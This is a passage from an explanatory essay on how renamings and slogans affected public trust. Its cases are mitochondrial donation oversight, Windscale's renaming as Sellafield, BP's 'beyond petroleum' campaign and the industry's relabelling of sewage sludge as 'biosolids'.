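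Some American doctors took the work to places with less oversight. The first, John Zhang of New York, carried out the procedure in Mexico in 2015, before Congress acted, when the need for FDA permission was already the obstacle. He announced the birth of a boy in 2016. According to BioEdge, his clinic later advertised trips to Guadalajara for about $80,000, until the FDA told it to stop marketing the technique. The FDA could object to the advertisements, but it could not evaluate a proposed trial, attach conditions to it or require doctors to follow the children.

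By 2026, clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine were selling mitochondrial donation to women without mitochondrial disease as a way to "rejuvenate" older eggs, according to a *Nature* investigation described in BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*. The clinics charged more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. *Nature* found no high-quality study to justify this use. A British fertility counsellor said more patients were asking her about mitochondrial donation, believing it resembled ICSI, the routine injection of a sperm into an egg. British law still allows the technique only for serious mitochondrial disease, and doctors are still following the Newcastle children closely.

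### The name or the regulator?

The reassuring name probably contributed a little to public acceptance in Britain. "Three-parent baby" stayed in the headlines throughout, so MPs and the public accepted the technique even though they kept hearing its most alarming name. The majority in the Commons was 254. A definition in a consultation response may have moved some votes, but it is hard to believe it moved that many. Parliament had to approve the regulations only once, and a reassuring phrase needed to last only seven months, from July 2014 to February 2015. A wording experiment at the time could have measured the effect.

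There is more evidence for the regulator's part, but outsiders cannot easily tell from it whether the HFEA would ever refuse an application. McFarland and colleagues report that the HFEA approved all 32 applications it had decided. This is partly because doctors had already filtered the cases. They reviewed 196 referrals and offered PGT to 36 women for whom it might work. The HFEA's actions before 2017 are better evidence that it was willing to set limits. It commissioned repeated safety reviews and then confined treatment to women with no good alternative.

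The comparison with the United States suggests the same conclusion, although American politics over embryos differs in too many ways for a clean test. Americans heard much the same names, including "mitochondrial replacement", and their legislators still refused to allow the procedure. British MPs could vote yes without judging the safety of each case themselves, because they were leaving that decision to a regulator that had already overseen fertility clinics for more than twenty years.

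## Energy: how Windscale became Sellafield

Sellafield, known to most people as Windscale until 1981, is a nuclear site on the coast of Cumbria in north-west England. It covers 265 hectares and has more than 1,000 buildings. From 1952 to 2022 its main business was reprocessing, which means chemically separating plutonium and unused uranium from spent reactor fuel. People who feared Windscale were mostly remembering things that had happened there, unlike the patients who feared nuclear magnetic resonance because they misunderstood the word "nuclear".

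### The fire and the leaks

The name "Sellafield" is older than "Windscale". A munitions factory stood at Sellafield during the Second World War, and Clement Attlee's government then chose the site to make plutonium for a British bomb. The site was renamed Windscale in 1947, as work on the reactors began, according to *What is Sellafield*, a blog post by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body that now owns it.

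The plutonium came from two reactors, or "piles", large blocks of graphite loaded with uranium and cooled by air. Radiation gradually stores energy in graphite, and the operators had to release it now and then by heating the core. They were doing this in October 1957 when fuel in one pile overheated and caught fire. According to The Irish Times' *History of plant is catalogue of leaks, fires and explosions*, three tonnes of uranium were alight at the height of the fire. Radioactive iodine drifted over the countryside, and the authorities banned milk from the surrounding farms. Estimates put the eventual cancer deaths at about 100, though epidemiological studies suggest fewer. According to the environmental group Bellona, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the technical findings because he feared they would damage confidence in the nuclear programme.

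The site remained Windscale for more than 23 years after the fire, although people often give the fire as the reason it was renamed. David Singmaster, in *Windscale, Cumbria*, calls the change "consequent", and The Irish Times' *The ghost of the Windscale Man looms large* makes the same connection.

The more immediate trouble began in the 1970s, under the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL). In October 1976 staff found contaminated water seeping from a waste silo, according to *Windscale contaminated water seepage* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. In 1977 a public inquiry into a proposed new reprocessing plant, THORP, put Windscale in the national news, and in May 1978 the Commons approved the plant by 224 votes to 80. In March 1979 workers drilling near the silo found a second leak, of highly radioactive liquid from a building unused for about twenty years.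 Inspectors estimated that more than 100,000 curies had escaped. That is several times the radioactivity of the iodine released in the 1957 fire, although this leak went into the soil rather than the air. In July a fire in another building contaminated eight workers.

### Why BNFL changed the name

BNFL adopted the name Sellafield in March 1981. Some accounts say May, which is probably when the company announced it. The Earl of Avon, an energy minister, gave the official reason in the Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 21 December 1983*). He said that the site included both the Windscale reprocessing plants and the Calder Hall power station, and that the new name covered all of it "because of organisational and managerial changes". He added that Sellafield was the old name for the locality.

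All of this was true, and BNFL's 1977 planning application had already given the address as "Windscale and Calder Works, Sellafield". But a reorganisation explains only why the company wanted one name for the whole site, not why it passed over the better-known name. Many observers concluded that BNFL wanted to get away from its reputation, but BNFL denied this.

The timing partly supports the critics. On 9 April 1981, weeks after the change, the Health and Safety Executive published a review of BNFL's safety management at the site. The energy minister Norman Lamont told the Commons that the review had found "serious deficiencies" in the past and procedures that still needed improvement, according to that day's Hansard. The reviewers had given BNFL some of their conclusions during the review, so the company probably knew roughly what was coming when it chose the new name. But the reviewers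 also wanted clearer managerial responsibilities, which makes a genuine reorganisation that spring quite plausible. Without BNFL's internal papers, it is hard to say which motive mattered more.

### Inspectors, a television programme and a contaminated beach

The new name did not change what inspectors could do. They required BNFL to report on its progress after six months, and in January 1982 they found that progress substantial (Hansard, 27 January 1982). They also investigated the reprocessing plant's release of radioactive iodine in October 1981 (Hansard, *Sellafield incident*). The amount was insignificant, but BNFL admitted the release only after several days of rumours.

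On 1 November 1983, Yorkshire Television broadcast the documentary *Windscale: the Nuclear Laundry*. It alleged that childhood leukaemia was much more common near the site than nationally, and that household dust in a nearby town contained plutonium. The next day the environment secretary, Patrick Jenkin, told the Commons that reports had exaggerated the radiological danger. He also announced that Sir Douglas Black, a former president of the Royal College of Physicians, would examine the alleged cancer cluster (Hansard, 2 November 1983).

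In his July 1984 report, Black confirmed that leukaemia was unusually common among young people in Seascale, the village next to the site, but he found that the estimated radiation doses were too small to explain it. He offered local people "qualified reassurance" and asked for more research. The government then set up a standing committee of outside experts on radiation and health, so the documentary led to a lasting increase in independent scrutiny.

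Ten days after the broadcast, the site began discharging radioactive liquid that contaminated a beach. Jenkin explained to the Commons how it happened (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 December 1983*). Staff were washing out the reprocessing plant during annual maintenance when, through a management error, they sent unusually radioactive liquid to a tank that emptied into the sea. They tried to move it to another tank but only partly succeeded, and they discharged a significant quantity through the pipeline between 11 and 16 November.

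The public learned of the discharge by accident, when Greenpeace divers who had come to block the pipe surfaced covered in contamination. A BNFL spokesman, Jake Kelly, confirmed to Multinational Monitor (1984) that the company did not have to report the discharge until the slick reached the beach. On 30 November the government advised people to avoid unnecessary use of the nearby beaches, because anyone handling the most radioactive debris could quickly exceed the annual dose limit for skin. The advice covered ten miles of coast (Hansard, 22 December 1983) and still applied in mid-February.

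Both inspectorates published critical reports, and BNFL accepted all their recommendations, as Jenkin told MPs (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 February 1984*). The Director of Public Prosecutions brought criminal charges, and the company was eventually fined £10,000. A court had initially fined Greenpeace £50,000 for defying an order to leave the pipe alone.

In 2000 the government published a list of BNFL's fines since 1971 in Hansard (*HC Deb 05 May 2000*). It shows one fine at Sellafield before the renaming, of £500, and nine from 1983 to 1997, totalling £111,500. Fines are a rough measure of scrutiny, since they also depend on how many offences the operator commits, but these figures are evidence against the idea that the new name helped BNFL escape attention.

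The next scandal came in 1999, when it emerged that workers at a small plant making fuel from plutonium and uranium for a Japanese utility had falsified measurements of the fuel pellets. Some had copied old figures instead of measuring again. The inspectors traced the practice back to 1996. A Commons motion by the MP Eddie McGrady, *Bnfl Nuclear Facility At Sellafield* (2000), called for the entire site to be closed. BNFL's chief executive resigned, and the company had to take the fuel back from Japan. The list of fines from May 2000 includes none for the falsification.

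### How the new name acquired a bad reputation

From the beginning, people used the two names together. One minister spoke of "Sellafield—Windscale" (Hansard, 29 October 1981), and another wrote "Sellafield (formerly Windscale)" a month later (Hansard, 30 November 1981). BNFL also used both names in its reply to the Yorkshire Television documentary, which survives in an Irish government file published by CAIN (1983). The reply refers to operations "at Sellafield" and discharges "from Windscale". The old name's associations passed to the new one faster than on the euphemism treadmill, because almost every mention of the new name reminded people of the old one.

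The events of November 1983 would have done damage under any name. To judge how much the old reputation added, one has to look for reactions to the old name or to the renaming itself. There were a few, and they amounted to a mild backlash. The documentary makers put "Windscale" in their title more than two years after BNFL had dropped it. When the Marquess of Ailesbury asked the question that Avon answered, he also asked whether the government expected further changes of name "in the light of recent events". In 1986 Lord Jenkins of Putney asked the government to change the name back (Hansard, 20 February 1986).

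MPs who questioned Jenkin about the discharge mostly asked about incompetent management, closed beaches and lost tourism, and nearly all of them said "Sellafield". Dale Campbell-Savours, a local MP who supported nuclear power, complained that every public statement about contamination was hurting Cumbria's industry. It seems likely that the new name got most of its bad reputation from new incidents, while the old name helped journalists present them as part of a longer history. No survey appears to have compared the two names.

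The reputation also varied with distance. Macgill and Phipps report in *Sellafield controversy* that much of the press portrayed local people as frightened and angry. Paul Francis Wainwright surveyed the Cumbrian town of Cockermouth in 1994 and reports in *Public opinion and nuclear power* (1995) that people were fairly friendly to the industry, and to BNFL in particular. But more of them welcomed environmental groups, which they saw as watchdogs, than supported BNFL's presence.

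Jobs help to explain this. In the week before Christmas 1983, while the beach warning was in force, Copeland borough council gave BNFL planning permission for THORP. Jenkin expected the plant to create about 3,000 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones. Parliament had approved the same plant in 1978, when the site was still Windscale. BNFL got permission for its most important project under both names, each time soon after bad publicity, which suggests that the name mattered little to the people who decided.

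By 2002 BNFL's bad publicity had put civil servants off the word "nuclear", so they called a planned organisation to clean up old nuclear sites the Legacies Management Authority. Jason Niss reported in *A nuke by any other name* (2003) that they later changed their minds and it became the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA). The NDA now uses the old site name with some pride. Its blog post *Windscale* begins "Before we were Sellafield, we were Windscale" and calls the early workers pioneers. The old name may have become safer to use because current bad news is about Sellafield.

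### The visitors' centre and the discharge figures

After the 1983 discharge, BNFL tried advertising. It rejected its first campaign as too political and from 1986 invited people to visit the site's exhibition instead, according to *Sellafield Visitors Centre*, a case summary from the advertising industry body IPA. A larger centre, costing £5 million, opened in June 1988. More than two million people eventually visited it, according to the NDA's *A trip down memory lane*. Its author, who worked in communications at the site, recalls that BNFL had not previously wanted to publicise its work.

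The IPA credits the campaign with doubling visits in early 1992 from a year earlier. But higher attendance did not show that the public trusted BNFL, and visitors could not check what the company chose to display. Six years after the centre opened, Francis Wainwright still found that a surprisingly large number of local people knew little about nuclear power. The falsification of fuel data began in 1996, a year after BNFL had refurbished the centre at a cost of millions. Its exposure shaped opinion of the company far more than the exhibits had, and The Independent later described confidence in BNFL as "scraping rock bottom".

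Published measurements were a better basis for warranted trust. Hunt, a scientist at the fisheries ministry, reported the site's discharges and traced how radioactivity could reach people through fish, shellfish, fishing gear and edible seaweed (Hunt 1985). His report was the thirteenth in its series, so the government was already publishing such data before the beach incident. Outside scientists could check the figures against their own samples.

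By November 1983, BNFL had cut its discharges of plutonium and similar elements by 80% in ten years, and it was building a treatment plant to reduce caesium discharges to a tenth of their recent peak. Both efforts began before the documentary, and neither was related to the name. In 2020 the Environment Agency significantly lowered the site's discharge limits again, partly because THORP had closed (*Decision document*, 2020).

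### The site in 2025 and 2026

Sellafield's operators have continued to break the law occasionally. In 2005 staff discovered that a broken pipe had leaked 83,000 litres of acid containing uranium and plutonium into a sealed concrete chamber. They should have noticed the leak within days but took eight months, according to the Birmingham Post's *Sellafield fined £500,000 after leak*. The operator paid a £700,000 fine in 2013 for sending radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill (ONR's *Sellafield fined after incorrect disposal of radioactive waste*) and a £400,000 fine in 2023 after a worker fell from a ladder and broke his back (ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined after worker scaffolding ladder fall*).

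The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now inspects the site, has recently given it mixed reviews. In October 2025 it judged the British nuclear industry satisfactory overall, in *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry, reports regulator*. Early in 2025 it returned Sellafield's physical security to routine oversight, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and its 2025/26 annual report also records a reduced level of attention to the site's cyber security. But it was still pressing for faster removal of the oldest hazards and pursuing shortfalls in record-keeping across the site.

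In December 2025 an ONR inspector examined how well Sellafield learned from incidents that could have been serious, and gave it three Amber ratings, which call for improvement (ONR's *Sellafield* (2026)). The 1981 review had also found that managers failed to learn from earlier events. A different company now runs the site and does different work there, so the two findings may have different causes.

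The Commons Public Accounts Committee was harsher in June 2025, criticising the slow pace of the clean-up and reporting that the operator had missed most of its annual targets for removing waste from the most hazardous buildings. One of these, the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, has been leaking radioactive water into the ground since 2018. Staff had also found this silo leaking in 1976, when the site was called Windscale.

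## Energy: BP and "Beyond Petroleum"

In July 2000, the oil company BP introduced a sunburst logo and the slogan "beyond petroleum". Unlike British Nuclear Fuels' "Sellafield", which is only a place name, the slogan was an evaluative name that BP could be accused of failing to live up to. Outsiders have since been able to compare its promise about BP's future with the company's spending, accidents and plans. They can now do the same with Anthropic's "responsible scaling" policy, which Anthropic has changed.

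### The campaign and its budget

BP never formally took the name Beyond Petroleum. It had been called BP Amoco since a merger in 1998, and after buying ARCO and Burmah Castrol, it wanted one brand for all of them. It gave this reason in its launch announcement, Scoop's *BP Unveils New Global Brand To Drive Growth*, and said it hoped to expand its retail business by more than 10% a year. The design firm Landor replaced BP's shield and Amoco's torch with a green, white and yellow sun. Landor also put the initials "bp" in lower case to symbolise "beyond petroleum", according to Design Week's *Landor gives BP image some 'dynamic energy'*.

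Two years later, BP's regional president Bob Malone gave a reason that had more to do with stigma. "The oil business has a negative reputation," he said in Murphy's *Is BP Beyond Petroleum?* (*Fortune*, 2002). "We are trying to say that there are different kinds of oil companies."

BP spent about $7 million preparing the brand and planned to spend another $25 million a quarter, mainly on signs and advertising. Newsday later put the campaign's budget at $200 million. By Murphy's figure, BP had invested about the same amount, "more than $200 million", in solar power over six years. In 2001 alone, BP spent $8.5 billion on finding and producing oil and gas. In CorpWatch's *BP*, published in December 2000, the campaigner Kenny Bruno pointed out that BP had become the world's largest solar company by paying $45 million for Solarex, while it had paid $26.5 billion for ARCO.

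According to *Can oil giants and green energy mix*, a *BusinessWeek* article reposted by GENI, no other giant oil company, except perhaps Shell, came close to matching BP's work on alternative energy. So Malone was right that oil companies differed, but the difference was small compared with what BP still spent on oil.

### What exactly had BP promised?

"Beyond petroleum" was a false description of BP in 2000, when the company produced the equivalent of 3.24 million barrels of oil a day. In BP's *Annual Report and Accounts 2000*, its chief executive, John Browne, told shareholders that for the moment there were "no viable substitutes for hydrocarbons". As a promise about the future, the slogan had no deadline, so BP could hardly break it. Malone conceded to Murphy that BP was decades away from fulfilling it.

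But BP also made narrower promises that people could check. In the same annual report, it wrote that the brand "symbolizes our commitment" to environmental and social performance as well as profit, and that its safety goals were no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment. According to The Independent, BP pledged to sell cleaner petrol in more than 40 cities by the end of 2000, cut its own greenhouse gas emissions by 10% by 2010, invest $500 million in solar power over three years, and build a solar business worth $1 billion by 2007.

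BP kept the first two promises. It was selling cleaner fuels in 56 cities by the end of 2000. It reached its emissions target in 2001, nine years early, and saved $600 million, according to the environmental writer Erik Assadourian. The target covered emissions from BP's own operations but not from the fuel its customers burned. BP seems to have fallen well short on solar investment. It had promised $500 million over three years, but Murphy's total for six years, including two of those three, is a little over $200 million. In March 2013 Bob Dudley, the second chief executive after Browne, told a conference that BP had "thrown in the towel on solar". After 35 years of trying, he said, "we really never made money" (Michigan Public (2013)).

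BP thus kept the pledges that suited an oil company and gave up the business that might have taken it beyond oil.

### Three accidents and a production target

BP's 2000 annual report has a picture of its Texas City refinery under the heading "Cleaner fuels". In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Federal investigators blamed cost-cutting and weak safety management, among other things. A year later a corroded BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of crude oil onto the tundra.

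On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed eleven workers. About 206 million gallons of oil escaped before engineers contained the leak in July. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of the risky decisions had saved them time and money. BP pleaded guilty to eleven counts of manslaughter. By 2022 it had paid more than $60 billion in fines, settlements and other costs (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, *Penalties for industrial accidents*, 2022).

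In August 2020, ten years after the spill, BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% from the 2019 level by 2030, which came much closer to the old slogan. In February 2023, after a year of high oil prices and record profits, it reduced the planned cut to 25%. In February 2025 it abandoned the target, planned to raise output instead, and cut its planned spending on renewables. Because the target had a baseline, a percentage and a date, anyone could measure each retreat more precisely than they could have measured a retreat from "beyond petroleum".

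Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026, inherited BP's return to oil and gas. In October BP announced a charge of $3 billion to $4.5 billion on its "transition businesses", which include electric-vehicle charging, bioenergy and renewables, according to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). O'Neill has also put the American biogas business up for sale, along with BP's oil and gas assets in the British North Sea. BP used to have a division called "gas and low carbon energy", but since July 2026 its two main divisions have been Upstream and Downstream, the oil industry's traditional terms (Mishra, *BP announces two-segment overhaul to simplify operations*, 2026). O'Neill is due to present a new strategy on 15 December (The Business Index, *BP's Meg O'Neill Heads Into Her First Strategy Reveal*, 2026).

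### What happened at the petrol stations

By 2008, when the advertising campaign ended, many Americans believed its message. In a survey that year, a third of respondents considered BP a "green" brand, and it ranked as the greenest of the major oil companies. The survey deserves some caution because it came from Landor, the firm that had designed BP's logo. But if it is even roughly right, the explosion in Texas and the spill in Alaska had not destroyed BP's green image.

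The 2010 spill gave economists a chance to estimate what that image was worth. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, collected 2009 and 2010 prices from 5,526 petrol stations in the eastern, midwestern and Gulf Coast states. They subtracted each state's average wholesale price to roughly estimate each station's margin per gallon. Their sales data covered only purchases made at 4,997 stations with one brand of fleet card, a payment card for drivers employed by businesses and town councils.

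They compared BP's stations with stations in zip codes that had no BP, because a rival across the road might have cut its prices too. Their method, difference in differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect of the spill = (change in BP's margin) − (change in the other stations' margin)

During the five months of the spill, margins at BP's stations were about 4.5 cents a gallon higher than before it, while margins at the other stations were 5.6 cents higher. The spill therefore reduced BP's margins by an estimated 1.1 cents a gallon compared with what they would have been without it. This estimate assumes that both groups' margins would otherwise have risen by the same amount, which is plausible because their prices had followed similar trends until then.

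Retail margins fell most in May 2010, by 2.9 cents, or about 18% of a typical margin. Fleet-card sales were 4.2% lower than they would otherwise have been in May and 7.5% lower in June. Margins mostly recovered after September, but sales stayed about 3% lower for the rest of the year. Independent dealers own or lease most American petrol stations, so drivers who avoided BP partly punished people who had nothing to do with the well.

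The economists then looked at how much BP spent on corporate and environmental advertising in each television market from 2000 to 2008. A direct comparison could mislead, since BP may have advertised most where people already liked it. To avoid this problem, they counted the elections in each market. Candidates for mayor, governor and senator buy a lot of advertising, which leaves less room for companies, and the law fixes election dates in advance. Markets with more elections therefore had less BP advertising, for reasons that should be unrelated to local opinion of the company.

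On this estimate, an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a market (one standard deviation) reduced the loss by 1.44 cents a gallon, nearly the whole effect of the spill on prices. A direct comparison that did not use the elections found a smaller protective effect. BP's share of stations fell by about 6% in zip codes with below-median advertising, presumably because some dealers switched brands, and did not detectably fall in the others. The economists call this result only suggestive. They found no protective effect on fleet-card sales, perhaps because those drivers are unusual or because BP's stations had already cut prices to keep customers.

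In *Beyond reproach* (American Economic Association, 2020), Chyn suggests that old advertisements helped BP because advertising can convince consumers that "negative events are accidental or bad luck". Nobody asked the drivers what they believed, so they may simply have been used to the brand. But the protection seems to have been stronger in places with more hybrid cars, environmental group members and Green Party donors, and advertisements for BP's shops and other sidelines did not show the same pattern. This favours Chyn's explanation, although the evidence comes from the weaker method, which does not use the elections.

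If he is right, the campaign harmed warranted trust. The customers most concerned about the environment were the most willing to excuse a spill that BP's own decisions had helped cause. This also means a company can buy some protection from the consequences of an accident without spending anything to prevent one. Barrage and colleagues doubt that truth-in-advertising rules would solve this, because a regulator can ban a false statement but will struggle to show that a picture of the sun is false. They prefer fines and pollution taxes, which depend on what a company does.

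### Target or shield?

Many people drew the opposite lesson, that the slogan made BP's troubles worse by exposing it to charges of hypocrisy. Critics certainly attacked the slogan itself from the start, which is backlash in the strict sense. At the launch, Greenpeace said BP stood for "Burning the Planet" (BuildingGreen's *BP Solarex Renamed BP Solar* (2000)). A year before the Gulf spill, a critic told the BBC (2009) that "you can't promise in an advert what you aren't delivering". Campaigners were then asking what was green about the Alaskan spill or extracting oil from tar sands. In July, a columnist in Associated Press' *Once Lauded, BP No Corporate Citizen* (2010) contrasted the Gulf spill with a decade of "splashy ads".

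It is harder to show that this harmed BP. McGuire and colleagues used daily consumer surveys that score brands from −100 to +100. To estimate how BP would have scored without the 2010 spill, they combined fifteen other brands into an artificial one that had closely tracked BP until that April. Shell made up about three-quarters of it. After the spill, BP fell more than 50 points below this comparison brand. It closed almost half of the gap within 18 months but was still about 15 points behind at the end of 2017. The green image clearly did not save BP's reputation, but a spill of that size would have badly damaged any oil company. Exxon had no comparable green slogan in 1989, and the Exxon Valdez spill still made it notorious.

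The same researchers found no lasting damage to the reputations of other oil companies. In 2010, Americans apparently believed that there were different kinds of oil companies, as Malone had wanted.

The petrol station study cannot rule out a hypocrisy penalty either. Drivers across the country saw the same national news. If the slogan made them angrier, BP's stations would have suffered in every market, and comparing markets with more and less advertising would not reveal it. The slogan may have increased anger everywhere while the advertising softened it where BP had spent most.

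Still, the evidence for protection is considerably better. It comes from thousands of stations and a reasonable substitute for an experiment, whereas the evidence for a penalty is mostly harsh criticism from journalists and campaigners. They had been making such criticisms since 2000, yet by Landor's figures a third of the public thought BP was green in 2008.

Neither effect changed the legal consequences much. American prosecutors and courts judged BP by the deaths and the oil spill, and its advertising did not prevent a criminal conviction or a bill of more than $60 billion. McGuire and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in BP's stock market returns over the seven years after the spill, although their estimates for the first two years were large enough that some readers might consider them economically important.

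## Agriculture: how sewage sludge became biosolids

Sewage sludge is the solid matter that treatment plants remove from waste water. American utilities produce millions of tons of it a year and put more than half on land, mostly as fertiliser. Since 1991 the industry has called the treated material "biosolids". Few Americans learned the word, whereas BP spent heavily to make people notice "beyond petroleum". The hazard that has damaged biosolids most became a public issue more than 25 years after the renaming.

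### What sludge is and where it went

Fresh sludge is a grey-brown liquid, about 97% water. It contains human and food waste, live microbes, metals and traces of whatever chemicals households and factories have put down the drain. Most treatment plants hold it in a digester, a tank in which microbes break it down and many of the germs die. According to NEBRA's *Official Usage of the Term "Biosolids"* (2000), a note from a New England trade body, the industry calls the material "sludge" until it meets the federal and state requirements for use on soil, and "biosolids" after that. The difference is real, since federal rules forbid farmers to spread untreated sludge, but how much it matters depends on how good the requirements are.

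Utilities needed somewhere to put a growing amount of sludge. *The 2002 Biosolids Public Knowledge and Perception Survey* (Connell, Smith and Beecher) cites government estimates of 4.5 million dry tons a year in 1972 and more than seven million by 1999. In 1988, Congress passed a ban on dumping sludge at sea that took effect at the end of 1991. That left landfills, incinerators and farmland, and farmland was often the cheapest.

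The utilities' professional association, now called the Water Environment Federation (WEF), had not always supported spreading sludge on land. PR Watch's *Sludge Industry Reveals "Resource Recovery" Spin* (2011), from a group that campaigns against the practice, reports that a WEF director once warned that sludge could carry viruses into the food chain, with results that "can be disastrous". By the 1990s, WEF's members were running out of other places to put sludge, and WEF supported the practice.

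### A contest for a better word

Peter Machno worked for Metro, Seattle's sewage agency, and was frustrated by opposition to using sludge on farms and in forests. He launched a national contest for a new name because, he said, "sludge" had negative connotations. The Seattle Times' *Its Name Is Mud, So Sludge Gets A New One* reported that the contest drew hundreds of suggestions, including Black Gold, Humanure and Bioslurp. Bruce Logan, a professor at the University of Arizona, won with "biosolids", and WEF agreed to promote it.

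NEBRA credits the contest to WEF and says the aim was to find a more precise term. Machno's explanation is better evidence of the motive, because he gave it at the time and had no obvious reason to make the motive sound worse than it was.

The new word was also not very precise. Logan reasoned that solids that go through a biological process are biosolids, a definition that would include material too contaminated to spread on any field. State regulators later defined the word in incompatible ways. New Hampshire reserved it for sludge that met the state's standards for reuse, while Michigan and Wyoming applied it to any residue from treating domestic sewage. Rhode Island had a "Class C" biosolids category for treated sludge that failed its limits on metals. Wisconsin made "sludge" and "biosolids" synonyms, which its biosolids coordinator later regretted.

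In Washington State, "biosolids" also came to mean only sewage sludge that meets quality criteria. Regulators there treat biosolids as a commodity and sludge that fails the criteria as solid waste.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the word "biosolids" without putting it into law. The Seattle Times reported that the agency had adopted the word, but NEBRA says it never did so officially, because federal law and regulations are hard to revise. The 1993 regulation kept the title "Standards for the Use or Disposal of Sewage Sludge", but a year later the EPA called it the "Biosolids Rule" in a plain-English guide. By 2005 the agency was defining biosolids as material that "can be safely recycled", which made the name evaluative, at least for anyone who read the definition.

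William Lutz, a Rutgers University professor who edited a journal on doublespeak, was sceptical of the word "biosolids" from the start. "Does it still stink?" he asked The Seattle Times. He said the word's one great virtue was that "your mind goes blank". He predicted that it would survive because a professional organisation was behind it, but would probably not enter general use.

He was right on both counts. The word was in dictionaries by 1998, but in the 2002 survey only about 14% of homeowners and house renters knew fairly well what it meant. The industry was happier with the result. *Biosolids management*, a 1990s article in the trade magazine *Pollution Engineering*, called "biosolids" "the official term for sludge being marketed to the public" and added that "apparently it's working". Its summary gives no figures to support that claim.

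### Nine metals

According to Beecher and Goldstein's *Public Perceptions of Biosolids Recycling* (2005), the 1993 regulation, Part 503, was meant to complete decades of research on the risks of sludge. It limits nine metals: arsenic, cadmium, copper, lead, mercury, molybdenum, nickel, selenium and zinc. It also divides biosolids into two classes by how many germs survive treatment. Class A has so few that the rule requires no special handling. Class B has more, so the rule restricts public access and grazing for a time after farmers spread it, though the restriction doesn't cover the workers who do the spreading. Farmers may apply only enough to supply the nitrogen their crop needs. Treatment plants usually do their own sampling.

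Part 503 does not require tests for drugs, flame retardants or most industrial chemicals. The Clean Water Act requires the EPA to review the rule at least every two years and to regulate any further toxic pollutants it identifies. *EPA Unable to Assess the Impact of Hundreds of Unregulated Pollutants* (2018), an audit by the agency's own Office of Inspector General, reports that the EPA had added none in more than 20 years. It also mentions that biosolids have a legal advantage other wastes lack, because spreading them in line with the rule counts as a "federally permitted release" under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land.

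In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the rule. It found "no documented scientific evidence" that the rule had failed to protect public health, but asked for more research to reduce "persistent uncertainty". PR Watch quotes the council's other finding, that the standards rested on outdated science. Both findings can be true, because scientists are unlikely to have documented a harm they have done little research on.

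The 2018 audit reported that studies from 1989 to 2015 had found 352 pollutants in biosolids for which the EPA lacked the data or tools to judge safety. Of these, 61 were on official lists of hazardous wastes, priority water pollutants or hazardous drugs. The EPA's centre for enforcing the rule had two employees for about 2,700 large treatment plants. Agency staff finished the reviews due in 2013 and 2015 only after the auditors showed them preliminary findings in March 2018.

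Defenders of biosolids objected that the audit's 352 pollutants were gaps in knowledge, not known dangers, and that finding a chemical doesn't show that it harms anyone. The State of Oregon tells residents that the audit left out much of the research, and that the inspector general declared all its recommendations "resolved" in July 2019. The first objection is fair. But the audit called recommendations "resolved" even when the EPA had agreed on a remedy but not yet carried it out, so the word doesn't show that the problems were fixed.

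The industry largely accepted the criticism of oversight. The Water Environment Federation gathered practitioners and experts in November 2019, and its *Biosolids National Convening* records their concern that oversight had been "hollowed out". Some states had only one person overseeing biosolids, sometimes part-time. Participants wanted more inspections, partly because weak oversight left the industry open to criticism. They also reported that the EPA had quadrupled its headquarters staff for biosolids over the previous year.

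### "Forever chemicals" on farms

PFAS are a large family of industrial chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products. People call them "forever chemicals" because they last so long in soil and water. Researchers have linked the two best known, PFOA and PFOS, to serious harm to health. PFAS reach treatment plants from factories, landfills and homes, and digestion does not destroy them. No federal limit covered PFOS, so a plant could meet every limit and call its product biosolids however much PFOS it contained.

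By the time of the 2019 meeting, a dairy farm in Maine had shut down after tests found PFAS in its milk. The chemicals may have come from paper mill sludge, not sewage. Maine first required tests of all biosolids, and in 2022 its legislature banned spreading sewage sludge on land. In 2024, farmers in Johnson County, Texas, sued Synagro, a company that sells fertiliser made from biosolids, over contamination of their land. They also sued the EPA for failing to regulate PFAS in biosolids.

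Maine's ban was expensive. The state had spread about 40% of its sludge on land, was short of landfill space, and had no sludge incinerators, according to a memorandum by the head of the EPA's water office, *Draft Guidance for Reducing Risk from Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (Kramer, 2026). Connecticut's 2024 ban on sludge containing PFAS cost little because the state already burned about 93% of its sludge.

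Starting in 2018, Michigan regulators instead traced PFOS to particular factories and made them treat their waste before discharging it into the sewers. Seven sewage treatment plants cut the PFOS in their sludge by up to 99%. The state also prohibits spreading sludge above a limit, which it lowered from 150 parts per billion (ppb) in 2021 to 100 by 2026. Regulators chose their original thresholds to find the worst polluters and did not base them on health evidence. Virginia has since approved a limit of 50 ppb.

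In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the EPA published a draft assessment of the risks from PFOA and PFOS in sludge. It modelled people who live on or near farms that use sludge, or who depend on those farms for food and water. In some scenarios, sludge with 1 ppb of either chemical could expose them to risks above the agency's thresholds, "sometimes by several orders of magnitude" (Oklahoma Farm Report's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Assessment to Advance Scientific Understanding*). One ppb is close to the smallest amount laboratories can detect. The draft did not assess risks to the general public, who buy food from many places.

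### The EPA changes its mind

Under President Trump, the agency abandoned that assessment. On 1 July 2026, it announced that the assessment relied on assumptions "too disconnected from real-world conditions" and proposed voluntary guidance instead (EPA, 2026). Kramer gave three reasons: the agency had not first surveyed PFAS in sludge nationally, it had modelled only higher-risk scenarios without estimating how common they were, and the public had misread 1 ppb as a safety limit.

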